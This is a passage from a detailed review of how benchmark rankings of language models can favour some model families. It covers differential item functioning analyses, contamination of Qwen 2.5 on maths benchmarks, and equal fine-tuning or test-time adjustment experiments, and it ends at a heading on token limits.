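If a tenth of the items in a benchmark give the first model this advantage and the rest favour neither model, its total score is 0.1 × 12.2, or about 1.2 points, higher. That is enough to change the ranking of two nearly tied models. The effect is smaller on easy items, because 0.5 logits raises a 90% chance of a correct answer only to 93.7%. If another tenth of the items favoured the second family by the same amount, the advantages would cancel out and the two models would tie, even though a fifth of the items showed DIF.

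The American test maker ETS would class a difference of 0.5 logits as moderate. Under the rules Briggs describes, a difference of about 0.64 logits or more is large, and ETS advises against using such an item unless content experts can justify it.

Researchers estimate ability from the same items they are checking, which introduces error. In the example, the favoured model's extra right answers raise its estimated ability by about 0.05 logits. Its advantage on the affected items then looks like 0.45 logits instead of 0.5, and it looks slightly weak on all the others. To reduce this error, researchers use a process called purification, in which they remove the items with the most DIF, estimate ability again from the rest, and repeat.

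Purification works only if some items are free of DIF. If every item gave the family a 0.5-logit advantage, the family's estimated ability would rise by 0.5 logits and no item would stand out. The method can therefore detect an advantage from a format that appears in some questions, but not from one that all the questions share.

Models of equal ability can also get different scores. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their mistakes are on items that differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones.

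### Near ties on five benchmarks

Zheng and Yang, in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether removing the items with the most DIF changes the order of closely matched models. They used published records of which questions each model answered correctly on MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Between 1,823 and 5,000 models had answered each benchmark in full. They sorted the models by name into five open-weight families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

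Many accounts, or "owners", had uploaded several models, which could share quirks unrelated to their family. Zheng and Yang therefore split the owners into two halves. They estimated abilities and family terms from one half, chose the low-DIF items, and used those items to score models from the other half. Then they swapped the halves. For the rankings, they kept only one model per owner and family, leaving 204 to 673 models per benchmark.

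The analysis allowed each model to have many abilities instead of one. The researchers chose the number of abilities by checking how well it predicted answers they had held back, and used between 8 and 128 depending on the benchmark and the half.

Taking only the items with the least DIF could have changed the benchmark's mix of subjects or its difficulty. To prevent this, the team sorted each subject's items into up to four difficulty levels and kept half of the items at each level. From a level with 40 items, for example, they kept the 20 with the least DIF and counted each one twice.

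A test of half the length will reverse some near ties by chance alone. As a control, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random half-length versions of each benchmark, with the same subjects, levels and weights. The near ties in this table are between models from different owners and different families:

| Benchmark | Tau between full and low-DIF rankings | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with low-DIF items | Reversed with random items (median) |
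|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau was at least 0.900 in every comparison, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs changed order. Near-tied pairs changed order far more often. On the first four benchmarks, the share that reversed was 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points higher with low-DIF items than with random items, and none of the 1,000 random versions reversed as many. On MMLU-Pro, about 145 of the 308 near-tied pairs changed order, close to the half expected if a narrow lead on the full benchmark did not predict which model led on the low-DIF items.

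WinoGrande shows no such excess. It has only 1,267 items, while each of the others has at least 5,761, and halving it at random was enough to reverse about a third of the near ties.

The one-point limit for a near tie is a convenient cut-off, and the effect extends beyond it. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, low-DIF items reversed the order of 23.6% of pairs, compared with 4.5% for random items. For HellaSwag, the figures were 7.4% and 2.2%.

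Zheng and Yang also checked whether the low-DIF items were just worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. They drew new random versions that matched the low-DIF items in this respect, and the excess on the first four benchmarks was still 14.2 to 24.0 points. The excess also remained after each of nine changes to the set of models, such as leaving out each family in turn or excluding models whose names suggested they were merged or distilled from others. WinoGrande had a significant excess only when they left out Mistral.

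### How much of the effect comes from families

Two Qwen models have the same family term on every item, so DIF between families cannot reverse their order. Yet nearly tied models from the same family also switched order more often with low-DIF items than with random ones. The table shows this excess, in percentage points, for pairs from different families and pairs from the same family. The last column uses a second method of estimating ability.

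| Benchmark | Different families | Same family | Different families, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.6 | 10.5 | 23.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 16.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 24.4 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 19.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | −0.9 | −0.8 | 2.7 |

On the first four benchmarks, the excess within families was between 37% and 60% of the excess across families. Choosing low-DIF items must therefore change something besides the families' advantages, possibly the mix of skills in the test, which could reorder two Qwen models that different owners trained for different purposes. After allowing for this, Zheng and Yang still found an additional cross-family effect of 6.7 to 18.0 points. They added this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than those results.

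The first method quickly approximates abilities by compressing the table of answers, much as principal component analysis does. The second estimates abilities by fitting a logistic model directly to the right and wrong answers. Under the second method, the excess remained significant on the same four benchmarks but fell by more than half on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU.

The researchers did not repeat the same-family comparison with the second method. On BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, the whole cross-family excess under the second method is smaller than the same-family excess under the first, so without that comparison it is unclear whether a family-specific effect remains. The evidence for such an effect is stronger on MMLU-Pro.

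None of the five families benefited on every benchmark. Compared with the full benchmark, Gemma models scored an average of 2.0 points higher on MMLU's low-DIF items but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag's. Llama models scored 1.5 points lower on HellaSwag's low-DIF items and 0.1 points higher on WinoGrande's. A two-point shift could matter to someone who relies on MMLU alone, but such shifts would partly cancel in an index that combines several benchmarks.

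### Looking for a cause

The family differences are more than noise, because the same items tended to stand out when Zheng and Yang estimated the differences separately in the two halves of owners. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items with the most DIF in one half were also among those with the most in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. For these shared items, the two halves agreed on which family had the advantage 44% to 73% of the time. The same pattern appeared on WinoGrande, so an item can reliably favour a family without causing extra reversals in the ranking.

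The agreement shows that the patterns extend beyond individual owners, but not what caused them. Models from different owners may be built on the same Qwen or Llama model and inherit the effects of its developer's training.

To look for a cause, the researchers took 50 items per benchmark that had high DIF in both halves and paired each with a lower-DIF item of similar difficulty from the same subject. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 then labelled all 500 items for ten features, including factual knowledge, code, wordplay and negation, without being told which items had high DIF. No feature met the criteria for explaining the high DIF. The largest difference was in reasoning about space and time, which GPT-5.5 labelled as present 9.6 points less often in the high-DIF items. The difference was 0.8 points in GPT-5.4's labels.

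This is weak evidence that the questions' content is not the cause, because ten broad features could easily miss something specific and no human expert checked the labels. Human review may do better. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, subject experts examined questions from a chemistry test and a university entrance exam to identify the kinds of task on which six chatbots did unusually well or badly compared with people.

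Mistakes in the answer key could also favour a family that had learned the same mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used patterns in models' answers to flag suspect questions for experts to review, and up to 84% of the flagged questions had real faults. The labelling in Zheng and Yang's study would not have caught mistakes in the key because it did not involve solving the questions.

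### Translation as a comparison

Translating a question can change its difficulty by much more than the 0.5 logits in the example. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks, MGSM (school maths problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (in seven of its languages).

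Some languages are harder for models overall, so the team first had to put the difficulties on a common scale. As anchors it used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least from language to language. It then compared each remaining item with its English version:

| Benchmark | Tested items with significant DIF | Range across languages | Average change in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
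| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

Across both benchmarks, the average change was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance that a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty would answer correctly. Among items with significant differential item functioning (DIF), it was about 38 points. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

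These figures probably overstate the effect on a whole benchmark. The percentages leave out the anchors, the most stable quarter of the items, and would fall to about 36% and 24% if none of the anchors had DIF. The average changes also include some estimation error, since even an unchanged item would get slightly different difficulty estimates from two sets of answers.

Zheng and Yang measured family DIF mainly by the reversals it causes, so there is no direct comparison of its size with that of DIF between languages. Their consequences also differ. A question that becomes harder in Swahili for every model favours some families only if the change is larger for some than for others, which Dhar and colleagues did not test.

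### Real abilities that look like DIF

The most serious objection to these methods is that a skill missing from the model of ability can look like DIF. Suppose a few questions in a maths test require reading a short program. If researchers estimate only mathematical ability, a family that is good at code will have positive family terms on those questions, even though its advantage comes from a real skill that the test may be meant to cover. Briggs therefore treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a question is biased.

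Research on school tests supports the objection. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and maths questions, then identified the words that drove the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had deliberately included. Maeda and Lu suggest that this is why expert reviews of questions with DIF often produce confusing or inconclusive results. However, the language models explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF.

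Benchmarks for language models also combine abilities. The research institute Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models and identified two abilities, safety and general reasoning. In HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, success on some kinds of question correlated closely with safety, but success on requests for copyrighted song lyrics correlated with it much less. If a study treated all of HarmBench as measuring one ability, the lyrics questions could show DIF for a model family trained to be strict about copyright. Item ratings such as the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues could help identify such cases.

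Zheng and Yang's main defence is that they allowed for up to 128 abilities. But in five of their ten fits, predictions were still most accurate at the largest number they could try, so some abilities may be missing.

Another reply is that language models may not have many separate abilities. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which researchers hid 20% of models' answers and predicted them from one ability per model and one difficulty per question. The fit was good across all the datasets. However, if a family had an advantage of 0.5 logits on a tenth of the questions, the overall accuracy of the predictions would hardly change, but the advantage could determine which of two nearly tied models ranks higher.

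Zheng and Yang also tried to hold abilities fixed directly by matching each low-DIF item with an item outside the low-DIF set that had a similar difficulty and drew on the same estimated abilities to a similar degree. With each difference limited to 0.5 logits, they found matches for less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items by weight on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. They found only one pair on MMLU.

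HellaSwag offered more substitutes, which covered 31% of the weight under a looser limit of one logit. Under that limit, low-DIF items still reversed 6.9 points more near ties than the matched controls, but this difference was no longer significant under the stricter limit. The attempt therefore does not show whether missing abilities explain most of the reversals.

Adding more abilities can hide an unfair advantage. The estimation does not use family labels, but family is one of the main ways in which models differ, so one of 128 "abilities" could largely record whether a model is a Qwen. If Qwen's developers had trained their models on a particular question format, that ability could absorb the advantage, which would then count as skill and no longer appear in the family terms. With too few abilities, however, a real difference in skill can look like DIF, and the right number of abilities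 cannot be determined from the models' answers alone.

### Estimating ability from few models

IRT was designed for tests with many test takers and relatively few questions, but AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined the consequences by simulation. They generated artificial answers based on six real benchmarks, so that they knew the true abilities and difficulties, and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions.

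The classical tools were sometimes impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the size, but they could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Model families make a non-normal distribution likely, because models in the same family may cluster around similar abilities.

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson had usable answers from 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They had too few models to run a confirmatory factor analysis. GPT-4o's ability estimate was unusually low and had a wide margin of error, which they attributed to unstable estimation.

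They concluded that the questions measure a single general ability, partly because an index of how far one factor dominates was 0.998. The index is weak evidence for this because they calculated it from a model that allows only one ability, and because its formula gives 0.993 for 428 questions that each have a correlation of only 0.5 with that ability.

Zheng and Yang studied thousands of models, so a shortage of models is much less of a concern. They also did not assume that abilities follow any particular distribution. But changing the estimation method cut their estimated effect by more than half on two benchmarks, which suggests that the size of such effects is uncertain even with plenty of data.

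With fewer models, simpler versions of IRT are safer. Dhar and colleagues used three versions to choose the most informative half of the questions in each subject of Global MMLU, then ranked models they had left out of the fitting. The version that included only each question's difficulty had a median rank correlation of 1.00 with the full set. The correlation fell to 0.83 when they added how sharply each question separates models, and to 0.69 when they also added guessing. Randomly chosen questions did about as well as that last version, at roughly 0.7.

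Researchers may also be able to get more information from each model by combining its right-or-wrong answers with the probabilities it assigns to answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out simulations to test whether this makes the estimates more precise.

### Low-DIF items as a robustness check

An evaluator can use low-DIF items to check a narrow lead. Suppose a Llama model leads a Qwen model by 0.6 points on a full benchmark. If the Llama model also leads on the low-DIF items, the result depends less on questions that favour particular families. If the order reverses, the evaluator should not present either model as better based on that benchmark.

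The evaluator should run the same check with random items. On WinoGrande, a reversal would be little evidence that the choice of questions matters, because random halves reverse near ties as often as low-DIF items do. On MMLU, a reversal is better evidence, because low-DIF items reverse about 41% of near ties and random items 16%.

Zheng and Yang warn that low DIF does not make an item a better measure of ability and that high DIF does not justify removing one, so the ranking on low-DIF items is not a corrected version of the original. A question that requires a skill only one family has mastered would show high DIF, but it may be one that a good test should include. Low DIF also does not automatically make an item suitable as an anchor, which testing organisations use to link successive versions of a test.

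The check also requires item-level answers from many models in each family. Zheng and Yang set a minimum of 20 models per family for their main analysis. This is easy to meet for open-weight families, because the public can upload modified versions, but much harder for closed ones. Sharma and colleagues, who deliberately covered recent models from several developers, began with 12 from OpenAI and six from Anthropic.

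## Experiments that equalise training before the test

DIF analysis cannot detect an advantage that every item in a benchmark shares. To look for one, researchers can give every model the same extra training for the kind of task in the test, then retest them all. If one group's lead disappears, it probably came from preparation that the other models lacked.

### Practice and leaked questions

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks when training a model. The developers of Qwen 1.5 added instructions and answers to the pretraining data, and the StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. More subtly, Google and Meta chose the mix of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how well trial models did on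 benchmarks. The three researchers consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

Contamination helps mainly with the leaked items, whereas training on thousands of other four-option questions may slightly improve a model's performance on every item. A model trained on the homeostasis question itself may reproduce the answer, but that won't help it with the next question.

In *Hubble* (2025), researchers planted test items in training data. Models began to memorise items that appeared only once, but they mostly did no better on unseen items from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, they did worse on planted items in a new format than on items they had never seen.

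*Gaperon* (2025) deliberately added test data from some benchmarks late in the training of a set of English-French models. This raised scores on those benchmarks and on others that were left out, but not enough to give the models a major advantage over leading ones.

A developer can train a model on a benchmark's training set without much sign that the model has also seen the test set. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a contamination score on which 80% or more counts as high. Qwen 2.5's contamination score was 100% for GSM8K's training set but only 27% for its test set. Qwen's developers had deliberately trained on the training set and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. Most other models had similar scores for both sets.

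### Equal fine-tuning for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 open-weight base models from 2021 to mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the later training that makes it an assistant. The researchers estimated each model's training compute, C, as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They then fitted the formula

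A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the (log) compute below which models only guess, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because developers' reports began to mention training on test tasks at about that time. Moving it by two months in either direction made little difference.

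The newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models (trained them further) on the same data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap was 0.5 points on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and some rose from chance level by more than 10 points.

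The researchers also tested whether the method could remove an advantage they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be more than zero. In a second analysis, the researchers estimated how much of the newer models' lead came from anything other than training on the test task. The estimates were close to zero, but the standard errors were 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K, so the GSM8K result is compatible with a real difference of about six points in either direction.

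Equal fine-tuning also worked less well on some harder benchmarks. The team took the models it had already fine-tuned and tested them on five benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Benchmark | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
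| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning data did not suit the last two. For instance, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. But newer models may also be genuinely better at these harder questions.

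### The same questions with and without options

The clearest evidence about format comes from asking the same questions in two ways. A multiple-choice test shows the model all the options together, while a cloze test has it rate each one separately.

ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag are normally cloze tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as multiple choice. These are the gaps between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points:

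| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column, where the newer models led, were significant. Both formats used the same questions and correct answers, so the change of format alone created a lead of 11 to 12 points. The reverse change, converting MMLU to a cloze format, reduced the newer models' lead to 0.8 points.

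The researchers conclude that newer models led on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more or had memorised the test. The cloze results alone don't rule out memorisation, because *Hubble* found that memorised items may not help in a new format. The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence against it, because general practice would not have let the older models catch up if leaked answers had produced the lead.

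This is a real case of two groups of models with similar knowledge but different practice in the format.

Cloze tests are not neutral for every model, though. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared test set-ups on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters and three with at least 7 billion. They found that the best way to present a task depends on a model's size, so using one format for all models may favour some sizes.

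### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared three families whose training data probably contained very different amounts of material resembling the tests. Pythia's training text, The Pile, probably contained little. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, which may contain more, and Qwen 1.5's developers deliberately included instruction data.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 clearly outperformed the other two families at any given level of compute on both MMLU and GSM8K. All the Pythia models scored at about chance level, so making them larger seemed to bring no benefit. After equal fine-tuning, accuracy rose with compute in much the same way in all three families, and none looked better than the others.

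By the formula for compute, the largest Pythia model used only about a quarter as much compute as the smallest Llama 2 model, so the researchers could compare the two families' trends but not models with equal compute. Qwen 1.5's compute range overlaps with both. The result concerns how much accuracy a family gets from its compute, so the best models in each family may still score differently.

A broader comparison supports the finding. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text, including those in the Qwen, Baichuan and InternLM families, scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. After equal fine-tuning, the gaps were about one point. Many of the bilingual models were also newer, so this comparison is not fully independent of the one by date.

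Individual rankings changed too. On MMLU, models moved by an average of 4.8 places out of 56, and one moved by 16.

### Training for every benchmark

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later applied the idea to 24 varied benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), first as released and then after fine-tuning. For the second test, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested these on the usual test questions.

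The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which takes less computation than changing the whole model. The team trained each copy on the training questions up to five times, at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

After the models' training was equalised, the average Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Two typical benchmarks therefore ranked about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the training and 12% after it.

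NQ-Open, which asks for short factual answers, changed the most. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. As released, the Qwen 1.5 model with 14 billion parameters ranked about 50th of 61 on NQ-Open, just below a GPT-2 model with 335 million. After the training, it ranked about 14th. The Qwen family had looked unusually strong on MMLU and GSM8K but was at a disadvantage on NQ-Open, so unequal preparation can help or hurt the same family depending on the benchmark.

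The scores also came closer to varying along a single dimension. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance in the original scores and 86% after the training. The remaining variance, which includes any strengths and weaknesses specific to a family, fell from 30% to 14%.

Much of the agreement comes from comparing large models with small ones. Among models of similar size, tau was much lower:

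| Parameters (billions) | Tau as released | Tau after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still rank about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders after equal training, compared with about 40% before. Some of this disagreement is noise, because models of this size often have similar scores.

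The choice of benchmarks may also have made agreement look higher than it is in general. The team left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training, and a sixth whose ranking disagreed with almost all the others.

### Contamination in Qwen's maths scores

Equal training gives every model the same practice, but it does not erase answers a model has already memorised. A family that has seen more of a test than others may therefore keep its advantage. The best evidence of such unequal exposure concerns Qwen 2.5 and mathematics.

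Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest exactly. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of its text, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and answered it correctly, while Llama 3.1-8B produced a different question.

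This table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two benchmarks in the last rows contain problems that appeared after the Qwen models' release. Neither Qwen model could complete any of those problems, so a general ability to predict how maths problems end does not explain the results in the other rows.

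A model can sometimes complete a problem it hasn't seen in training, especially if only a few words are missing. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens by running the test with seven models on 60 recent AIME problems. When given 80% of each problem, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left. When given 40% or 60%, they completed none exactly. Wu and colleagues' results at 60% therefore remain valid.

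Anand also compared model families directly, counting a problem as a sign of memorisation if a model nearly reproduced its ending but models from other families typically did not. When models were shown 60% of each problem, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems met this criterion for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% for the smaller 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. The figure was at most 1.6% for each of the other five models, including two from Qwen 3. The evidence therefore suggests memorisation in Qwen2.5, not in the Qwen family as a whole.

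A low result does not prove that a model never saw the problems in training. Two of the five models were DeepSeek models built on Qwen2.5-Math, and they showed almost no sign of having memorised the problems, even though the test found strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had. Later training may have removed their ability to reproduce the problems but not the benefit of having seen them.

Contamination also affects models other than Qwen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that five of six models could recall MMLU questions and answer options exactly or almost exactly. The evidence for bias is therefore the large difference between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on the same problems.

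None of these studies shows how many points of Qwen's MATH-500 score come from memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems when given only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1-8B. But Qwen may have recalled the rest of a question and then solved it, and with the full text it might have solved the same problem without relying on memory.

### Equal practice without a training set

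Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, so evaluators have to find some elsewhere, and the choice affects the scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

One proposed method needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the model practises on that one question to learn the format. In the second, it produces 32 answers to each of the benchmark's questions without the answer key, and answers that match the most common one earn a reward. For example, if 20 of the 32 answers are 7, those 20 earn a reward, whether or not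 7 is correct.

Both stages can be necessary. On a set of clinical cases, one Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. This matched the majority vote, but the model's accuracy was only 25%.

The method raised the correlation between model rankings on the maths benchmarks GSM8K, which asks for a number, and MathQA, which is multiple choice, from 0.58 to 0.91. It uses one labelled question, and the choice of question changed MATH-500 accuracy by less than a point. For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for conventional fine-tuning.

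Wang and Heckel tested whether practising on test questions without the answers inflates scores. They trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. Accuracy on the two halves was nearly the same.

In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning averaged 27 points above the original, but the gap almost disappeared after the adjustment. A Llama base model scored 0.6% on MATH-500 and its fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After the adjustment, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model kept their lead, so the method does not make every model look the same.

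Some of these gaps may have shrunk for other reasons. The scores before adjustment came from different papers, each with its own test conditions. In the tests after adjustment, the researchers limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

Reinforcement learning may not be neutral either. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding random answers, or popular wrong ones, noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but barely changed or lowered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that the training on MATH-500 had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. The majority vote could also help Qwen in this way, which would put Llama models at a disadvantage against it.

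This matters less for Wang and Heckel's main comparison, because the original Qwen model and its fine-tuned versions share the same early training. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from the Qwen model adapting to the prompt format, which supports the idea that unfamiliarity with the format had lowered its original score. But most of the reasoning tests used Qwen2.5-Math models, and the method still needs a test across model families on problems that none of them has seen. It also does not suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers can take many forms and a majority vote is unreliable.

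### Models as users receive them

In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang argues that the usual ranking shows which model works best as released, while the adjusted ranking shows which adapts best to new data. Zhang accepts that most people use models as released, so they may not care how a model would do after extra training. The adjusted ranking is more useful for base models, since developers nearly always train them further before anyone uses them.

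Whether a finished model's lead is a real advantage for users depends on whether the practice behind it helps with anything besides the test. Skill at choosing between four options is of little use to someone who asks a model open questions about medicine, so the newer models' lead on MMLU is weak evidence of how well they would answer. Practice at school mathematics helps someone who wants maths problems solved, so much of the 19-point lead on GSM8K could be a real advantage, even though the older models could catch up with training.

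Comparing models at equal training compute also leaves out the cost of running them, which matters to users. Llama 3 8B took nearly as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B and scored about the same, so it gets little credit under the formula. But it has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

### Whether fine-tuning erases real differences

Extra training could also hide a real difference by teaching weaker models what stronger ones already knew. A set of 600,000 maths problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format. The GSM8K result therefore doesn't show how much of the original gap came from skill and how much from familiarity with the format, and GSM8K has no cloze version to check the result against.

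The objection is weaker for MMLU. According to Wang and Heckel, its practice questions are mostly reading comprehension, which would teach a model little about anatomy or law. The cloze version also removed most of the gap without fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also defend the method by measuring how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. If fine-tuning had scrambled or erased the differences between models, the two would not have agreed so well. For instruction-tuned models tau was only 0.51, so the defence is much weaker for the kind of model most people use. The team left the Gemma models out of this check because its software measured them unreliably.

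Equal fine-tuning could also introduce its own bias. If one family responded better to this fine-tuning than the others, it would gain on them across all 24 benchmarks, and the benchmarks would agree more closely, even though the family's models were no better at the tasks as released.

### Larger and closed models

The evidence comes from small, open and mostly old models. Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and the 2025 study tested none from after June 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer models led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning reduced these leads to 0.1 and 2.7 points. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to base models, but these were also small models from the same period.

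Today's leading models have had far more training for benchmark-like tasks. Neither study can show whether they have all had so much that little difference remains, or whether their developers have prepared them for different tests.

Testing this would be difficult because the developers of closed models often don't let outsiders fine-tune them easily. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developers are at fault, and that adjusted rankings would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. This reply doesn't help anyone who has to compare GPT with Claude now. Even when fine-tuning is possible, it takes a lot of computing. The 2025 study used about 10,000 hours on high-end chips for fine-tuning and about 400 for testing.

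Instead of fine-tuning, an evaluator can put a few solved examples in the prompt, which takes less compute and also works for closed models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, five examples raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. An evaluator can also ask the same questions in several formats. If Claude leads GPT on multiple-choice questions but not when both have to write out the answer, the lead may come from the format.

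## Effects of reasoning budget, prompt and answer format

An evaluator can keep the models and test items the same while varying the question format, how long a model may reason, how the prompt is worded, how software reads the answer or which tools the model works through. If a model family's lead disappears when one of these conditions changes, the lead depended on that condition, though this doesn't show which condition is the right one to test under.

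### Token limits

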